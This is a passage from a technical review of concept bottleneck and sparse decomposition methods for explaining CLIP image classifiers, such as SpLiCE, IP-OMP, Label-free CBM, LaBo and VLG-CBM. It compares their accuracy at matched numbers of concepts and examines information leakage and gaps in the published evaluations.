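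On CIFAR-100, the probe trained on CLIP embeddings does better on SpLiCE's output than the SpLiCE-trained probe at every budget. This is also odd, because a probe usually does best on the kind of input it was trained on. Overfitting could explain it if the SpLiCE-trained probe used the 15,000 word weights. Bhalla and colleagues write only that they trained it on "SpLiCE embeddings". They use the same phrase for the inputs to the CLIP-trained probe, which must be reconstructions because that probe takes 512 numbers as input.

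The high scores most likely come from a different metric. Bhalla and colleagues call the measure "performance" and don't define it. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores, could plausibly reach 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and would hide many of the errors that short lists cause. Yes-or-no accuracy averaged over the classes is less likely, because always answering "no" would already score 0.99 with 100 classes. It is also unclear which labels the probe predicted for MIT States, where each photograph has both a noun and an adjective. A score that stays at 0.883 whatever the input could come from a classifier that always picks the most common answer in an unbalanced task.

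None of these explanations is confirmed, and an error in the evaluation is also possible. The table is therefore poor evidence that three words are enough for a trained classifier, and it shouldn't be combined with the zero-shot accuracies, which are on a different scale.

Bhalla and colleagues also trained probes on SpLiCE's word weights for the CelebA faces, partly to test the effect of deleting words. Before any deletion, the probe scored 0.89 for gender and 0.88 for glasses. Zero-shot classification with SpLiCE scored 0.97 and 0.88, so training on labels didn't help with glasses and seems to have lowered the gender score by 8 points. The probe could have learned the zero-shot rule, so its lower gender score suggests a problem with the training, such as too few examples or too strong a penalty on the coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues give no score for a probe on the full CLIP embeddings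 of these faces, so the accuracy lost by using word weights is unknown here too.

### Words per clip and words per classifier

Peirone and colleagues trained probes on word weights for first-person videos. They used EgoMCQ clips from the 25 most common scenarios, such as cooking or sports, with 27,453 clips for training and 9,206 for validation. For each scenario, they trained a separate logistic regression classifier with an l1 penalty, which sets many of the classifier's coefficients to zero, just as the lasso's penalty does with word weights.

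They compared SpLiCE with GRACE, their trained decomposition:

| Method | Mean average precision | Concepts used by the classifiers (l0 norm) | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | 86.1 | 633.2 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| GRACE | 72.5 | 28.5 | 53.4 | 93.8 |

The l0 norm in this table counts the concepts that the classifiers use, whereas the figure of about 42 for SpLiCE in the EgoMCQ retrieval test counted the words in a clip's description. Since 633.2 isn't a whole number, it must be an average, most likely over the 25 classifiers. That would make it the same kind of count as the number of effective concepts (NEC). If Peirone and colleagues used the same 700-word vocabulary as in the retrieval test, the average classifier gave nonzero coefficients to about 90% of the words.

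The other two measures are disentanglement, which is high when each word matters for only one scenario, and completeness, which is high when a few words account for most of a scenario's classifier. SpLiCE scores low on both, so its classifiers rely on many words that also matter for other scenarios.

SpLiCE's precision is 13.6 points higher, but it uses about 22 times as many concepts per classifier. A stronger penalty would reduce that number, but Peirone and colleagues don't report SpLiCE's precision at around 28 concepts, so it is unclear which method would be more precise with the same number of concepts.

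The difference in length may also come partly from the scale of the weights. GRACE's weights for a clip always add up to 1, while SpLiCE's have no fixed total. If one method's weights are smaller, its classifiers need larger coefficients to have the same effect, and the l1 penalty suppresses larger coefficients more. The same penalty could therefore remove more of that method's concepts, unless the weights were first put on a common scale. Peirone and colleagues don't mention rescaling them. They also don't report a probe on the original video embeddings, which is needed to calculate how much accuracy either method loses.

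### Choosing concepts greedily with IP-OMP

Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (2023), designed a short concept list for a trained classifier. Their method, IP-OMP, combines two older algorithms, information pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). As in the game of twenty questions, information pursuit chooses each question to be the one whose answer is expected to reveal the most. OMP is a version of matching pursuit, the greedy alternative to the lasso, that refits all the weights after adding each entry.

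To connect the two, Chattopadhyay and colleagues imagine a random vector Z. The answer to the question about a concept is the dot product of that concept's vector with Z, and the quantity to guess is the dot product of the image embedding with Z. They prove that the most informative next concept is the one with the largest value of

|d⊥ · x⊥| / (‖d⊥‖ ‖x⊥‖)

Here x⊥ is what remains of the image embedding after projecting out the chosen concepts, and d⊥ is what remains of the candidate concept's vector after the same projection. The expression is the absolute cosine similarity between x⊥ and d⊥. Ordinary OMP omits the division by ‖d⊥‖, and in simulations with random dictionaries the two versions recovered the right entries almost equally often.

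For each image, the method runs in four steps:

1. It picks the concept with the highest absolute cosine similarity to the image embedding.
2. It finds the weights that bring the sum of the chosen concepts as close as possible to the embedding, with no penalty.
3. It picks the next concept by the formula above and refits all the weights, until the list reaches the chosen length.
4. A linear classifier, trained separately for each list length, predicts the class from the weights.

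Unlike SpLiCE's lasso, IP-OMP gives exact control over the number of concepts and avoids shrinkage. But it allows negative weights, and refitting can make them large. Suppose the vocabulary in the worked example also contained "terrier", with the vector (0.90, 0, 0.44). For the image (0.60, 0.40, 0.69), IP-OMP first picks "terrier", then "grass", and gives them weights of about 0.84 and 0.40. If allowed a third concept, it adds "dog", and the weights become about 1.57 for "terrier", 0.40 for "grass" and −0.81 for "dog". The sum now matches the embedding exactly, but "dog" has a large negative weight even though the image is a photograph of a dog.

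In one published example with nine concepts, a tiger gets positive weights for "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" and negative weights for "salty flavor" and "witch". In another, an aircraft carrier gets a large weight for "originated in Sussex, England", though the classifier gives that concept little importance. In a user study by Bhalla and colleagues, participants saw the six most important concepts for each of 20 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They rated SpLiCE's concepts as more informative and more relevant to the image than those from IP-OMP.

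The algorithm chooses concepts without using the labels, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues list as a limitation. It chooses them to reconstruct the embedding, so the first few may be features that are prominent in the picture but useless for telling the classes apart. The vocabulary partly makes up for this because it consists of features that GPT-3 listed for each dataset's classes.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues plotted accuracy for lists of up to 50 concepts on five datasets but didn't provide a table of values. They report that IP-OMP matched a label-free concept bottleneck model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365 with much shorter explanations. However, they measured length as concepts per image for IP-OMP and as nonzero classifier weights per class for the other model, so the lengths aren't directly comparable.

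In *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025) ran IP-OMP as a baseline. With ten concepts per image, it reached about 63% accuracy on ImageNet, which they describe as a significant decline from its accuracy with more concepts. They don't report a probe on the same full embeddings, so the accuracy cost is unknown. CLIP's ViT-B/32 reached 61.9% zero-shot in tests by Peirone and colleagues, but this isn't a fair baseline because IP-OMP's classifier learned from 1.28 million labelled images.

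Shorter lists take much less time to compute. Finding 50 concepts for every ImageNet training image took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, while finding ten took about 6 hours.

### Adjusting the concept vectors

Liang and colleagues argue that part of the accuracy loss comes from inaccurate concept vectors. CLIP learned from noisy captions, so its embedding for "stocky body" may not point exactly toward images of stocky bodies. They prove that, in an idealised model with concept vectors at right angles, errors of size ε in the vectors can raise IP-OMP's squared prediction error by at least an amount proportional to (k − 1)ε², where k is the number of concepts in the image.

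Their remedy, constrained concept refinement, uses the labels to train the concept vectors along with the classifier:

1. CLIP embeds the images and the GPT-3 concepts.
2. A step called concept dispersion moves the concept vectors apart by enlarging each one's angle to their average. This serves a similar purpose to SpLiCE's centring.
3. Each concept's score is its dot product with the image embedding. Scores whose absolute value is below a threshold become zero.
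4. A linear classifier predicts the class from the remaining scores.
5. Training adjusts both the classifier and the concept vectors, but no vector may move more than 0.1 from its position after dispersion.

The remaining scores don't form a decomposition, because their weighted sum isn't meant to reconstruct the embedding. The method also doesn't check whether one concept repeats another, so near-synonyms can all pass the threshold.

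The threshold controls the number of concepts only indirectly. Liang and colleagues report the averages:

| Dataset | Concepts in the vocabulary (approximate) | Average concepts per image | Average movement of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 130 | 11.1 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-100 | 820 | 19.7 | 0.061 |
| CUB | 210 | 27.5 | 0.062 |
| Places365 | 2,200 | 44.4 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet | 4,500 | 49.0 | 0.097 |

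They show the accuracies only as curves, but the ranking is clear from their text. Training the concept vectors gave higher accuracy than keeping them fixed on every dataset except CUB. The refined model also beat IP-OMP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when both used the same average number of concepts. On ImageNet and Places365 it beat IP-OMP's best result with any number of concepts, so its ImageNet accuracy with an average of 49 concepts must be above 63%. On both of those datasets, its average was above the suggested limit of 32 concepts, and there is no published accuracy for it on ImageNet with ten or 20.

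Some of the gain may come from information leakage. Moving a vector of length 1 by 0.1 leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to its starting point, but can change a concept's score by up to 0.1. That is a large change, because CLIP's similarities between photographs and matching texts are often only 0.2 to 0.3. Training could tilt "stocky body" slightly toward the breeds that the classifier needs to recognise, and with 49 active concepts, many such small shifts can add up to a large change in a class score. On ImageNet the average movement was 0.097, so most vectors moved almost as far as the 0.1 limit allowed, and a looser limit would probably have let them drift further.

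Liang and colleagues prove that refinement can bring the vectors closer to the true concepts, but only under conditions that their image experiments don't meet. The proof assumes that the concept vectors are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible for 4,500 vectors in a space with several hundred dimensions. It also limits the initial error. With 49 equally strong concepts per image, the limit is 1/(8√49), or about 0.018, less than a fifth of the movement allowed in the experiments. The evidence that the refined concepts keep their meaning is a set of example images whose highest-scoring concepts mostly look sensible.

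In one of those examples, the model mistook the inside of a bus for the inside of a train. Liang and colleagues found that the vocabulary had no concept that distinguishes the two, so labels can't fix this error.

In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) also use labels to improve the concept list, but they keep each vector matched to its name. After each adjustment, their method replaces the learned vector with the nearest text embedding from a large collection of phrases. If training moves the vector for "stocky body" closer to another phrase's embedding, the concept shown to the reader changes to that phrase.

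## Label-free and language-guided bottlenecks at equal numbers of concepts

SpLiCE uses the same word list for every task and picks words from it to reconstruct the image embedding. Most other concept bottleneck models start with a language model's descriptions of what each class looks like, then use labelled images to train a classifier that relates the descriptions to the classes. In published results, these models often come within a few points of the accuracy of the networks they are built on. They lose much of that accuracy when all are limited to the same small number of concepts. On CIFAR-100, with five concepts per class, the accuracy of four such methods ranges from 15% to 66%.

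### Label-free CBM

The concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues built in 2020 needed people to label every concept in the training images. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, handed this work to two existing models. GPT-3, a language model, supplies the concepts, and CLIP judges how well each one fits each image. The method works with any image classifier as its backbone and has four steps:

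1. For each class, GPT-3 lists the most important visual features, the things people usually see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts that CLIP hardly finds in the training images, and concepts too similar to a class name.
2. CLIP computes the similarity between every training image and every remaining concept, and the backbone computes its own features for the same images.
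3. A linear layer learns to turn the backbone's features into one score per concept. Training pushes each concept's scores to rise and fall across the images in the same pattern as CLIP's similarities. The method drops any concept whose pattern the layer can't reproduce well.
4. A final linear layer learns the classes from the concept scores, under a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Each class keeps about 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

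Step 3 compares the two patterns by standardising both sets of values, cubing them and taking their cosine similarity. A value two standard deviations above the mean becomes 8 after cubing, while a value one standard deviation above stays at 1. The layer therefore learns mostly from images in which the concept is obvious.

| Dataset | Backbone | Concepts in the list | Backbone accuracy | Label-free CBM | Cost in points | Sparse layer on the backbone's features |
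|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP RN50 | 128 | 88.80% | 86.40% | 2.4 | 82.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP RN50 | 824 | 70.10% | 65.13% | 5.0 | 58.34% |
| CUB | ResNet-18, trained on CUB | 211 | 76.70% | 74.31% | 2.4 | 75.96% |
| Places365 | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 2,202 | 48.56% | 43.68% | 4.9 | 38.46% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13% | 71.95% | 4.2 | 74.35% |

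The last column gives the accuracy of an equally sparse final layer that uses the backbone's features directly. It does better than the concepts on CUB and ImageNet, where the backbone had already trained on the same classes, and worse on the other three datasets. A plausible reason for its advantage on the first two is that such training ties individual features closely to the classes, so 30 of them are enough to classify well.

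Here, removing the filter on class names only raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.89% to 71.93%. By contrast, adding the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary substantially raised the accuracy of SpLiCE's zero-shot classifier. Class names help a trained final layer less because it can learn from labels which concepts go with a class such as the red-breasted merganser.

### LaBo

LaBo, the method that *Language in a Bottle* introduces, puts its effort into choosing the concepts and doesn't train a concept layer. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model splits them into short phrases. A selection step then keeps 50 phrases per class. It adds them one at a time, always taking the phrase that most increases

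F = α × discriminability + β × coverage

Discriminability is high for phrases that CLIP matches to images of only a few classes. Coverage measures how close each candidate phrase is to the nearest selected one, so it rewards a varied selection. Without it, the 50 phrases for a badger might all describe its striped fur.

Each phrase's score is the dot product of its CLIP embedding with the image embedding. In the final layer, every class has a positive weight for every phrase, including those written for other classes. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, each class score therefore depends on 50,000 phrases. Each class's weights start higher for the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class, and training then adjusts them.

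On 11 datasets with CLIP's ViT-L/14, LaBo averaged 85.72% accuracy with all the labelled training images, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe on the same embeddings. With only one labelled image per class, LaBo scored 63.35% and the probe scored 51.69%, because LaBo's descriptions make up for missing examples. At four images per class, the two were about equal. With the smaller RN50 backbone and full training data, LaBo scored about 1 point below the probe on both CIFAR datasets (87.9% against 88.8%, and 69.1% against 70.1%).

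With plenty of labels, the choice of phrases has little effect on LaBo's accuracy. Choosing 50 per class at random gave 85.06%, less than a percentage point below the careful selection. Keeping only one per class still gave 78.95%, but on ImageNet that means 1,000 phrases, more than the embedding's 768 dimensions.

The phrases also don't reliably describe what their scores measure. Annotators looked at the ten images CLIP ranked highest for each of the most heavily weighted phrases. They judged that the phrase applied to only 14% of those images, on average over the 11 datasets.

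### CDM

A fixed set of concepts for each class is too rigid, according to Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*. Their concept discovery model (CDM) switches concepts on and off separately for each image. The score of class k is

score_k = Σ z_i s_i β_ik

where s_i is CLIP's similarity between the image and concept i, β_ik is a learned weight, and the switch z_i is either 0 or 1. The probability that a switch is on depends on the image embedding x:

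P(z_i = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x · a_i))

The vector a_i is learned from the class labels, while a penalty pulls every probability toward 0.0001. A concept therefore tends to stay off unless switching it on helps classify the image.

CDM uses the same concept lists as label-free CBM. Panousis and colleagues report the average share of concepts that are on, which gives the approximate number per image:

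| Dataset | RN50: concepts on per image | RN50: accuracy with all concepts / with switches | ViT-B/16: concepts on per image | ViT-B/16: accuracy with all concepts / with switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 81.90% / 86.50% | 2 | 94.45% / 95.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77 | 63.40% / 67.60% | 28 | 79.00% / 80.50% |
| CUB | 45 | 64.70% / 72.26% | 28 | 75.10% / 79.50% |
| Places365 | 182 | 52.90% / 52.70% | 176 | 54.40% / 52.58% |
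| ImageNet | 384 | 71.20% / 72.20% | 314 | 77.90% / 79.30% |

Only the CIFAR results with RN50 have matching baselines, the 88.80% and 70.10% in the label-free CBM table. The bottlenecks are 2.3 and 2.5 points less accurate, respectively. For the other datasets, the paper's baselines are networks trained directly on birds or on ImageNet, so the differences reflect the effects of both the concepts and the backbone.

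On CUB with RN50, using the switches to turn off most of the 211 concepts raised accuracy by 7.6 points, although a subset of the scores can't contain more information than the full set. Using fewer concepts may reduce overfitting. But the switches also receive the whole image embedding and are trained on the class labels, so the pattern of which concepts are on can indicate the species, regardless of the concepts' names.

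A test by Yamaguchi and colleagues gives some support to this. They measured how accurately CDM identified 312 human-labelled attributes in bird photographs. It scored 45.6%, compared with 60.5% for their own Z-CBM, which needs no training, and 71.6% for a model trained on the attribute labels.

### The same 12 datasets and the same backbone

Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared all these methods on 12 image datasets using the same backbone, CLIP's ViT-B/32. Z-CBM decomposes each image into phrases from a list of 5 million. Here it predicts the class with a linear classifier trained on CLIP embeddings instead of with the class prompts. The concept counts in the table come from each method's usual settings.

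| Method | Mean accuracy | Cost in points | Concepts in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 78.98% | – | none |
| Z-CBM with a trained classifier | 78.31% | 0.7 | roughly 205 to 512 per image |
| CDM | 76.39% | 2.6 | 2 to 384 per image, depending on dataset and backbone |
| Label-free CBM | 74.87% | 4.1 | 25 to 35 per class |
| LaBo | 74.04% | 4.9 | 50 per class in the list, and every class uses the whole list |

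Z-CBM loses 0.7 points in a matched comparison, with a trained classifier on both sides of the comparison. A measurement of this kind is missing for SpLiCE. But Z-CBM's result uses hundreds of phrases per image, while Label-free CBM loses 4.1 points with a much shorter list for each class, so the table doesn't show which method is better at any given list length.

The competing methods may also have been run with poor settings. On ImageNet, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured 62.5% for CDM and 58.0% for label-free CBM, both with ViT-B/32 and concepts from GPT-3. Panousis and colleagues had reached 72.2% for CDM with RN50, which is generally the weaker backbone. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' test, zero-shot CLIP scored 61.9%, so label-free CBM did worse after training on ImageNet labels than CLIP did without them.

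### Why random concepts can be accurate

Even with equal settings, high accuracy would be weak evidence that a model uses the meaning of its concepts. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the best classifier relies on x₁ alone. Someone adds two arbitrary concepts: "pizza", with the score x₁ + x₂, and "umbrella", with the score x₁ − x₂. A final layer that gives each a weight of one half gets

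½ (x₁ + x₂) + ½ (x₁ − x₂) = x₁

The bottleneck now classifies exactly as well as the embedding, although neither concept's name is related to the task. This is called information leakage, because the scores contain information about the class that isn't in the names.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Let the embedding have d numbers, and let each of k concept scores be the dot product of the embedding with a random vector. Take any linear classifier on the full embedding, with weight vector w. The best linear function of the k scores reproduces the classifier's output with an expected squared error of at most

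λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction.

The proof uses the fact that a final layer combining k scores can produce only weight vectors in the k-dimensional space spanned by the random vectors. On average, this space captures a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. The missing part has an average squared length of (1 − k/d) ‖w‖², and multiplying this by λ_max gives the largest average error it can cause. Once k reaches d, the random vectors almost surely span the whole d-dimensional space, so no part of w is missing.

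ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. Any 512 concepts with linearly independent vectors also bring it to zero, whether or not their names are sensible. LaBo uses far more than 512 concepts on ImageNet, which may help explain why randomly chosen phrases did almost as well as carefully selected ones.

The theorem describes how well a final layer could do, but training may not find that layer. LaBo has more than enough phrases to match the probe on many of the 12 datasets, yet it had the lowest average. The bound also limits the error in the class scores, which doesn't translate directly into lost accuracy, and it assumes that the final layer may use every concept.

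Zero-shot classification with SpLiCE is much less open to this kind of leakage because the class prompts fix how much each word counts, so training cannot adapt the classifier to hidden patterns. This is consistent with tests by Bhalla and colleagues, where random directions had poor zero-shot accuracy. A probe trained on word weights lacks this protection. Random directions often rebuild the embedding about as closely as words do, and a probe could learn from labels how to use them. Probe results for SpLiCE therefore need a separate control that uses a random dictionary.

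### Accuracy with five concepts per class

The argument behind the theorem weakens when the final layer can use only a few scores. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_k Σ_i [β_ik ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, and the bracket is 1 when concept i has a nonzero weight for class k and 0 otherwise. To reach a target, they start with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights and relax it step by step. They then take the solution closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the count matches the target.

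VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from an object detector instead of from CLIP's similarities. A language model first lists visual features for each class, as in label-free CBM. For each training image, the detector Grounding DINO searches for the features listed for that image's class and draws a box around each one it finds. The method discards features the detector never finds, such as "loud music". The remaining detections serve as yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer, and a sparse final layer then learns to predict the classes. In some training examples, the method crops the image to a single box so the concept layer learns what that feature looks like on its own.

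Judged against human labels on CUB, the detector found about 97% of the features that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. The human labels contain errors too, so the detector's real error rate is uncertain.

The comparison at NEC 5 uses CLIP's RN50 for every method. It includes a layer of random concepts and LM4CV, an earlier method that learns a small set of concepts shared by all classes.

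| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 59.74% | 60.38% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 52.88% | 31.35% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 24.27% | 41.97% |
| Random concepts | 67.55% | 29.52% | 18.04% | 25.37% |
| LM4CV | 53.72% | 14.64% | 3.77% | 3.63% |

With equal numbers of concepts, LaBo's accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 69.1% to 44.8%. Label-free CBM loses almost 9 points from the 65.1% it reached with 25 to 35 concepts per class. VLG-CBM stays within 4.4 points of the full embedding's 70.1%, and on CIFAR-10 it loses almost nothing.

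The rules suit some designs better than others. LM4CV gives every class a weight for every concept, so at NEC 5 it has only five concepts in total to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes. LaBo selects its phrases for a layer that uses all of them, and Srivastava and colleagues had to fit a new sparse layer to its scores. LaBo still averages 59.3% accuracy on CUB over six levels from NEC 5 to NEC 30, compared with 52.7% for label-free CBM.

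VLG-CBM's explanations also rely less on absent concepts. Label-free CBM standardises its scores, so a concept that scores below average can count as evidence and appear in the explanation as, for example, "NOT long, blue-gray wings". Such entries made up 23% of the five largest contributions per CUB image for label-free CBM and 0.6% for VLG-CBM. SpLiCE's descriptions have no such entries because it does not allow negative weights.

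A low NEC doesn't eliminate leakage, especially when the backbone has already learned the classes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CUB, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy at NEC 5, while label-free CBM reached 53.5%. The network itself scores 76.7%. Its features group the photographs by species, so even random concepts separate many of the birds.

### Labels that reveal the class

VLG-CBM has a more specific leak, because during labelling the detector checks each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If "webbed feet" is listed for mallards but not for gulls, no gull is labelled as having webbed feet, and the easiest way to predict the concept label is to recognise mallards.

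De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". On CUB, VLG-CBM still came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision. Part of its lead at NEC 5 therefore probably comes from how it assigns labels, though nobody has measured how much with the CLIP backbone.

When the detector searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell well below that of the original VLG-CBM, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words at high sparsity. The new concept layer also predicted the detector's labels poorly, averaging 62% on a ranking measure where guessing scores 50%.

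De Santis and colleagues compared models by their count of concepts per decision, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). With u₁, u₂, … as the absolute products of score and weight for image n and class k, in descending order, it is

NCC_τ = average over n and k of the smallest m with u₁ + … + u_m ≥ τ × (sum of all u_i)

They set τ to 0.95. If τ were 1 and no concept score were exactly zero, every nonzero weight would contribute to every decision, so NCC would equal NEC.

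The paper's own model, M-CBM, starts from features the backbone has already learned. GPT-4.1 names these features and then checks about 1,000 images for each one, regardless of class. DN-CBM, the model from *Discover-then-Name*, learns general concepts from CLIP embeddings. The table compares accuracy at NCC 5 and average accuracy over six NCC levels from 5 to 30.

| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
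|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained network, no bottleneck | 76.67% | – | 76.15% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every image | 69.12% | 72.25% | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 71.09% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 66.19% | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP RN50 | 38.21% | 48.98% | 46.71% | 57.24% |

M-CBM loses only 3 to 4 points with five contributing concepts (NCC 5). Its accuracy is nearly the same at NEC 5, with 72.5% on CUB and 71.2% on ImageNet. The difference is larger on ISIC2018, a set of skin images, where accuracy is 72.8% at NCC 5 and 69.4% at NEC 5. For the seven classes in ISIC2018, NEC 5 allows at most 35 concepts.

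Leakage is also a problem for M-CBM. On CUB, its real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at NCC 3 to 5, but similar accuracy from about NCC 10 upward. The accuracy of a bird classifier that uses 20 concepts per decision therefore doesn't show that the concept names mean anything.

### Twenty words per image as NEC and NCC

Neither Srivastava and colleagues nor De Santis and colleagues include SpLiCE in their comparisons, so how it would rank has to be inferred from its structure and related results.

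SpLiCE looks dense when measured by NEC. Its zero-shot classifier gives almost every word a nonzero coefficient for every class, as does an ordinary linear probe on the word weights, so NEC is about 15,000 whether an image gets five words or 50. A penalised probe can have fewer nonzero coefficients, as on the video clips that Peirone and colleagues tested.

A list of 20 words has an NCC of at most 20, and the exact value depends on how evenly the contributions are spread. If all 20 contributions are equal, 19 of them are needed to reach 95% of the total. If each is 80% as large as the one before, the largest 13 are needed, and if each is 60% as large, the largest six are needed. A list of 20 words therefore probably has an NCC between 6 and 19, while a list of five words always meets a limit of NCC 5.

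NCC can be misleading for zero-shot scores because it counts contributions that don't affect the prediction. If "outdoors" adds 0.10 to the score of every class, the prediction stays the same, but NCC counts the word as a large contribution to each class. Subtracting each word's average coefficient over the classes before counting would fix this. NCC leaves out the fixed offset from the image average because it doesn't belong to any word.

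Limiting SpLiCE to NEC 5 would be a harsh test, because most of a class's five word weights would be zero for a typical image. Label-free CBM scores every concept for every image, so a class's five concepts always provide five numbers. If each of a class's five words appears in the SpLiCE decompositions of 30% of its images, independently of the others, then 17% of the images have none of the five and give the classifier no positive evidence for the class.

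An NEC of 5 means that five concepts on average explain the score of one class, not that five concepts describe the picture. At NEC 5, M-CBM uses 2,343 different concepts across the ImageNet classes. Comparing two classes takes about ten concepts, and explaining why one class scored higher than the other 999 could involve nearly all 2,343. With SpLiCE, the same 20 words account for the word-based part of all 1,000 scores.

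DN-CBM is the closest substitute for a trained probe on SpLiCE's word weights, since it also describes CLIP embeddings with sparse, general concepts. With ViT-B/16, it reached 60% on ImageNet at NCC 5 and averaged 70% over the six levels. IP-OMP reached about 63% with ten concepts per image. A probe on 20 SpLiCE words might therefore score between 60% and 70% with a similar backbone. This is a rough guess because DN-CBM learned its concepts from images, while SpLiCE uses fixed word vectors. For RN50, DN-CBM's results suggest a range about 13 points lower.

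### What each kind of model is good for

Training on the task is the better choice when the classes are fixed and accuracy matters most. The advantage is largest on images that CLIP handles poorly, because a description in general-purpose words can't recover distinctions that CLIP never encoded. On the skin images, DN-CBM with ViT-B/16 had a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 42.5% at NCC 5. M-CBM, using a backbone trained on those images, reached 70.1%, and the backbone alone reached 75.4%.

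A sparse final layer also lets people correct the classifier itself. Oikarinen and colleagues changed ten of the 4.5 million final-layer weights in their ImageNet model after looking at some of its mistakes. The changes corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 others wrong. SpLiCE's zero-shot classifier has no learned class weights, so a person can edit the words for an image or rewrite a class prompt, but can't easily fix one bad link between a word and a class.

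The extra accuracy requires labelled images and often annotation that is expensive or slow. For M-CBM on ImageNet, the concept labels alone cost about $370 with GPT-4.1, and replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model lowered accuracy at NCC 5 from 72.2% to 56.8%. Checking every concept in every ImageNet image with VLG-CBM's detector would have taken about 300 days on one GPU.

The main argument for task-free words is that they make it easy to add new classes. To add "electric scooter" to a zero-shot SpLiCE classifier, the user writes one more prompt. The existing decompositions stay the same, and every image gets a score for the new class. Label-free CBM would need scooter concepts, labelled photographs of scooters and a retrained final layer, and it would probably need an extended concept layer too. LaBo falls between the two, because its descriptions let it learn a class from very few examples.

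Fixed words also make descriptions comparable between tasks. If "snow" appears in the decompositions of both wolves and ski resorts, it refers to the same vector in both. In a model trained for one task, the score called "snow" can shift toward whatever helps separate that task's classes. Adding a trained probe to SpLiCE keeps the shared words, but the probe needs labels for every new class and can rely on accidental patterns in the word weights.

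## Learned decompositions and what they give up

A short word list could lose accuracy because it contains too few words or because CLIP's fixed text embeddings are poorly suited to rebuilding image embeddings. Several recent methods learn part of the decomposition to avoid the second problem. Their results suggest that the two causes are linked. With hundreds of phrases per image, fixed text embeddings can match CLIP's accuracy, so fixing them mainly raises the number of words needed. Learned concepts lose less accuracy than SpLiCE, but the methods closest to CLIP's accuracy either use hundreds of concepts per image or don't state how many they use.

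The table compares SpLiCE with four of these methods: EZPC (Ozdemir and colleagues), GRACE (Peirone and colleagues), DN-CBM (*Discover-then-Name*) and PCBM-ReD (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026, *Concepts from Representations*).

| Method | Vectors behind the concept names | Negative weights | Concepts per image | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | centred text embeddings | no | 10 to 30 recommended | none |
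| GRACE | text embeddings, all rotated together | no | every word gets some weight | images with category labels |
| EZPC | text embeddings, each adjusted separately | allowed | about 490 above a low threshold | unlabelled images and class names |
| DN-CBM | learned from images, named afterwards | no | no exact figure | unlabelled images, plus labelled ones for the classifier |
| PCBM-ReD | text embeddings of phrases | allowed | 650 or more | unlabelled images, plus labelled ones for an optional classifier |

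### Concept cones

The nonnegative weighted sums of a set of concept vectors form a cone. A decomposition can rebuild an image embedding exactly only if the embedding lies in this cone. By Carathéodory's theorem, 512 words are then enough in a 512-dimensional space, though 20 may be far too few.

Without centring, the cone of text embeddings is narrow and lies away from the images. Ozdemir and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between the text embeddings of different ImageNet concepts. Suppose that every word on a list has a similarity of 0.7 to every other word and 0.3 to the image, near the top of CLIP's usual range for matching texts. The sum of many such words has a cosine similarity to the image of at most

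0.3 / √0.7 ≈ 0.36

Adding more words of this kind can't raise it further.

Centring removes most of this obstacle because it spreads the word vectors out. If 15,000 vectors pointed evenly in all directions of a 512-dimensional space, their cone would almost certainly fill the whole space. Real words are less evenly spread, but SpLiCE fully recovers CLIP's accuracy with 512 words, which suggests that its cone covers most of what matters for classification. Allowing negative weights also removes the restriction to a narrow cone, while GRACE rotates the cone toward the images.

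Learned concept vectors can also shorten the list of concepts, because training fits them to the image embeddings. In the earlier tests by Bhalla and colleagues and in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, learned vectors reconstructed image embeddings better than words did, but closer reconstruction didn't always improve classification.

### GRACE rotates the word space

GRACE trains one model for all images instead of solving a separate lasso problem for each. It works in four steps:

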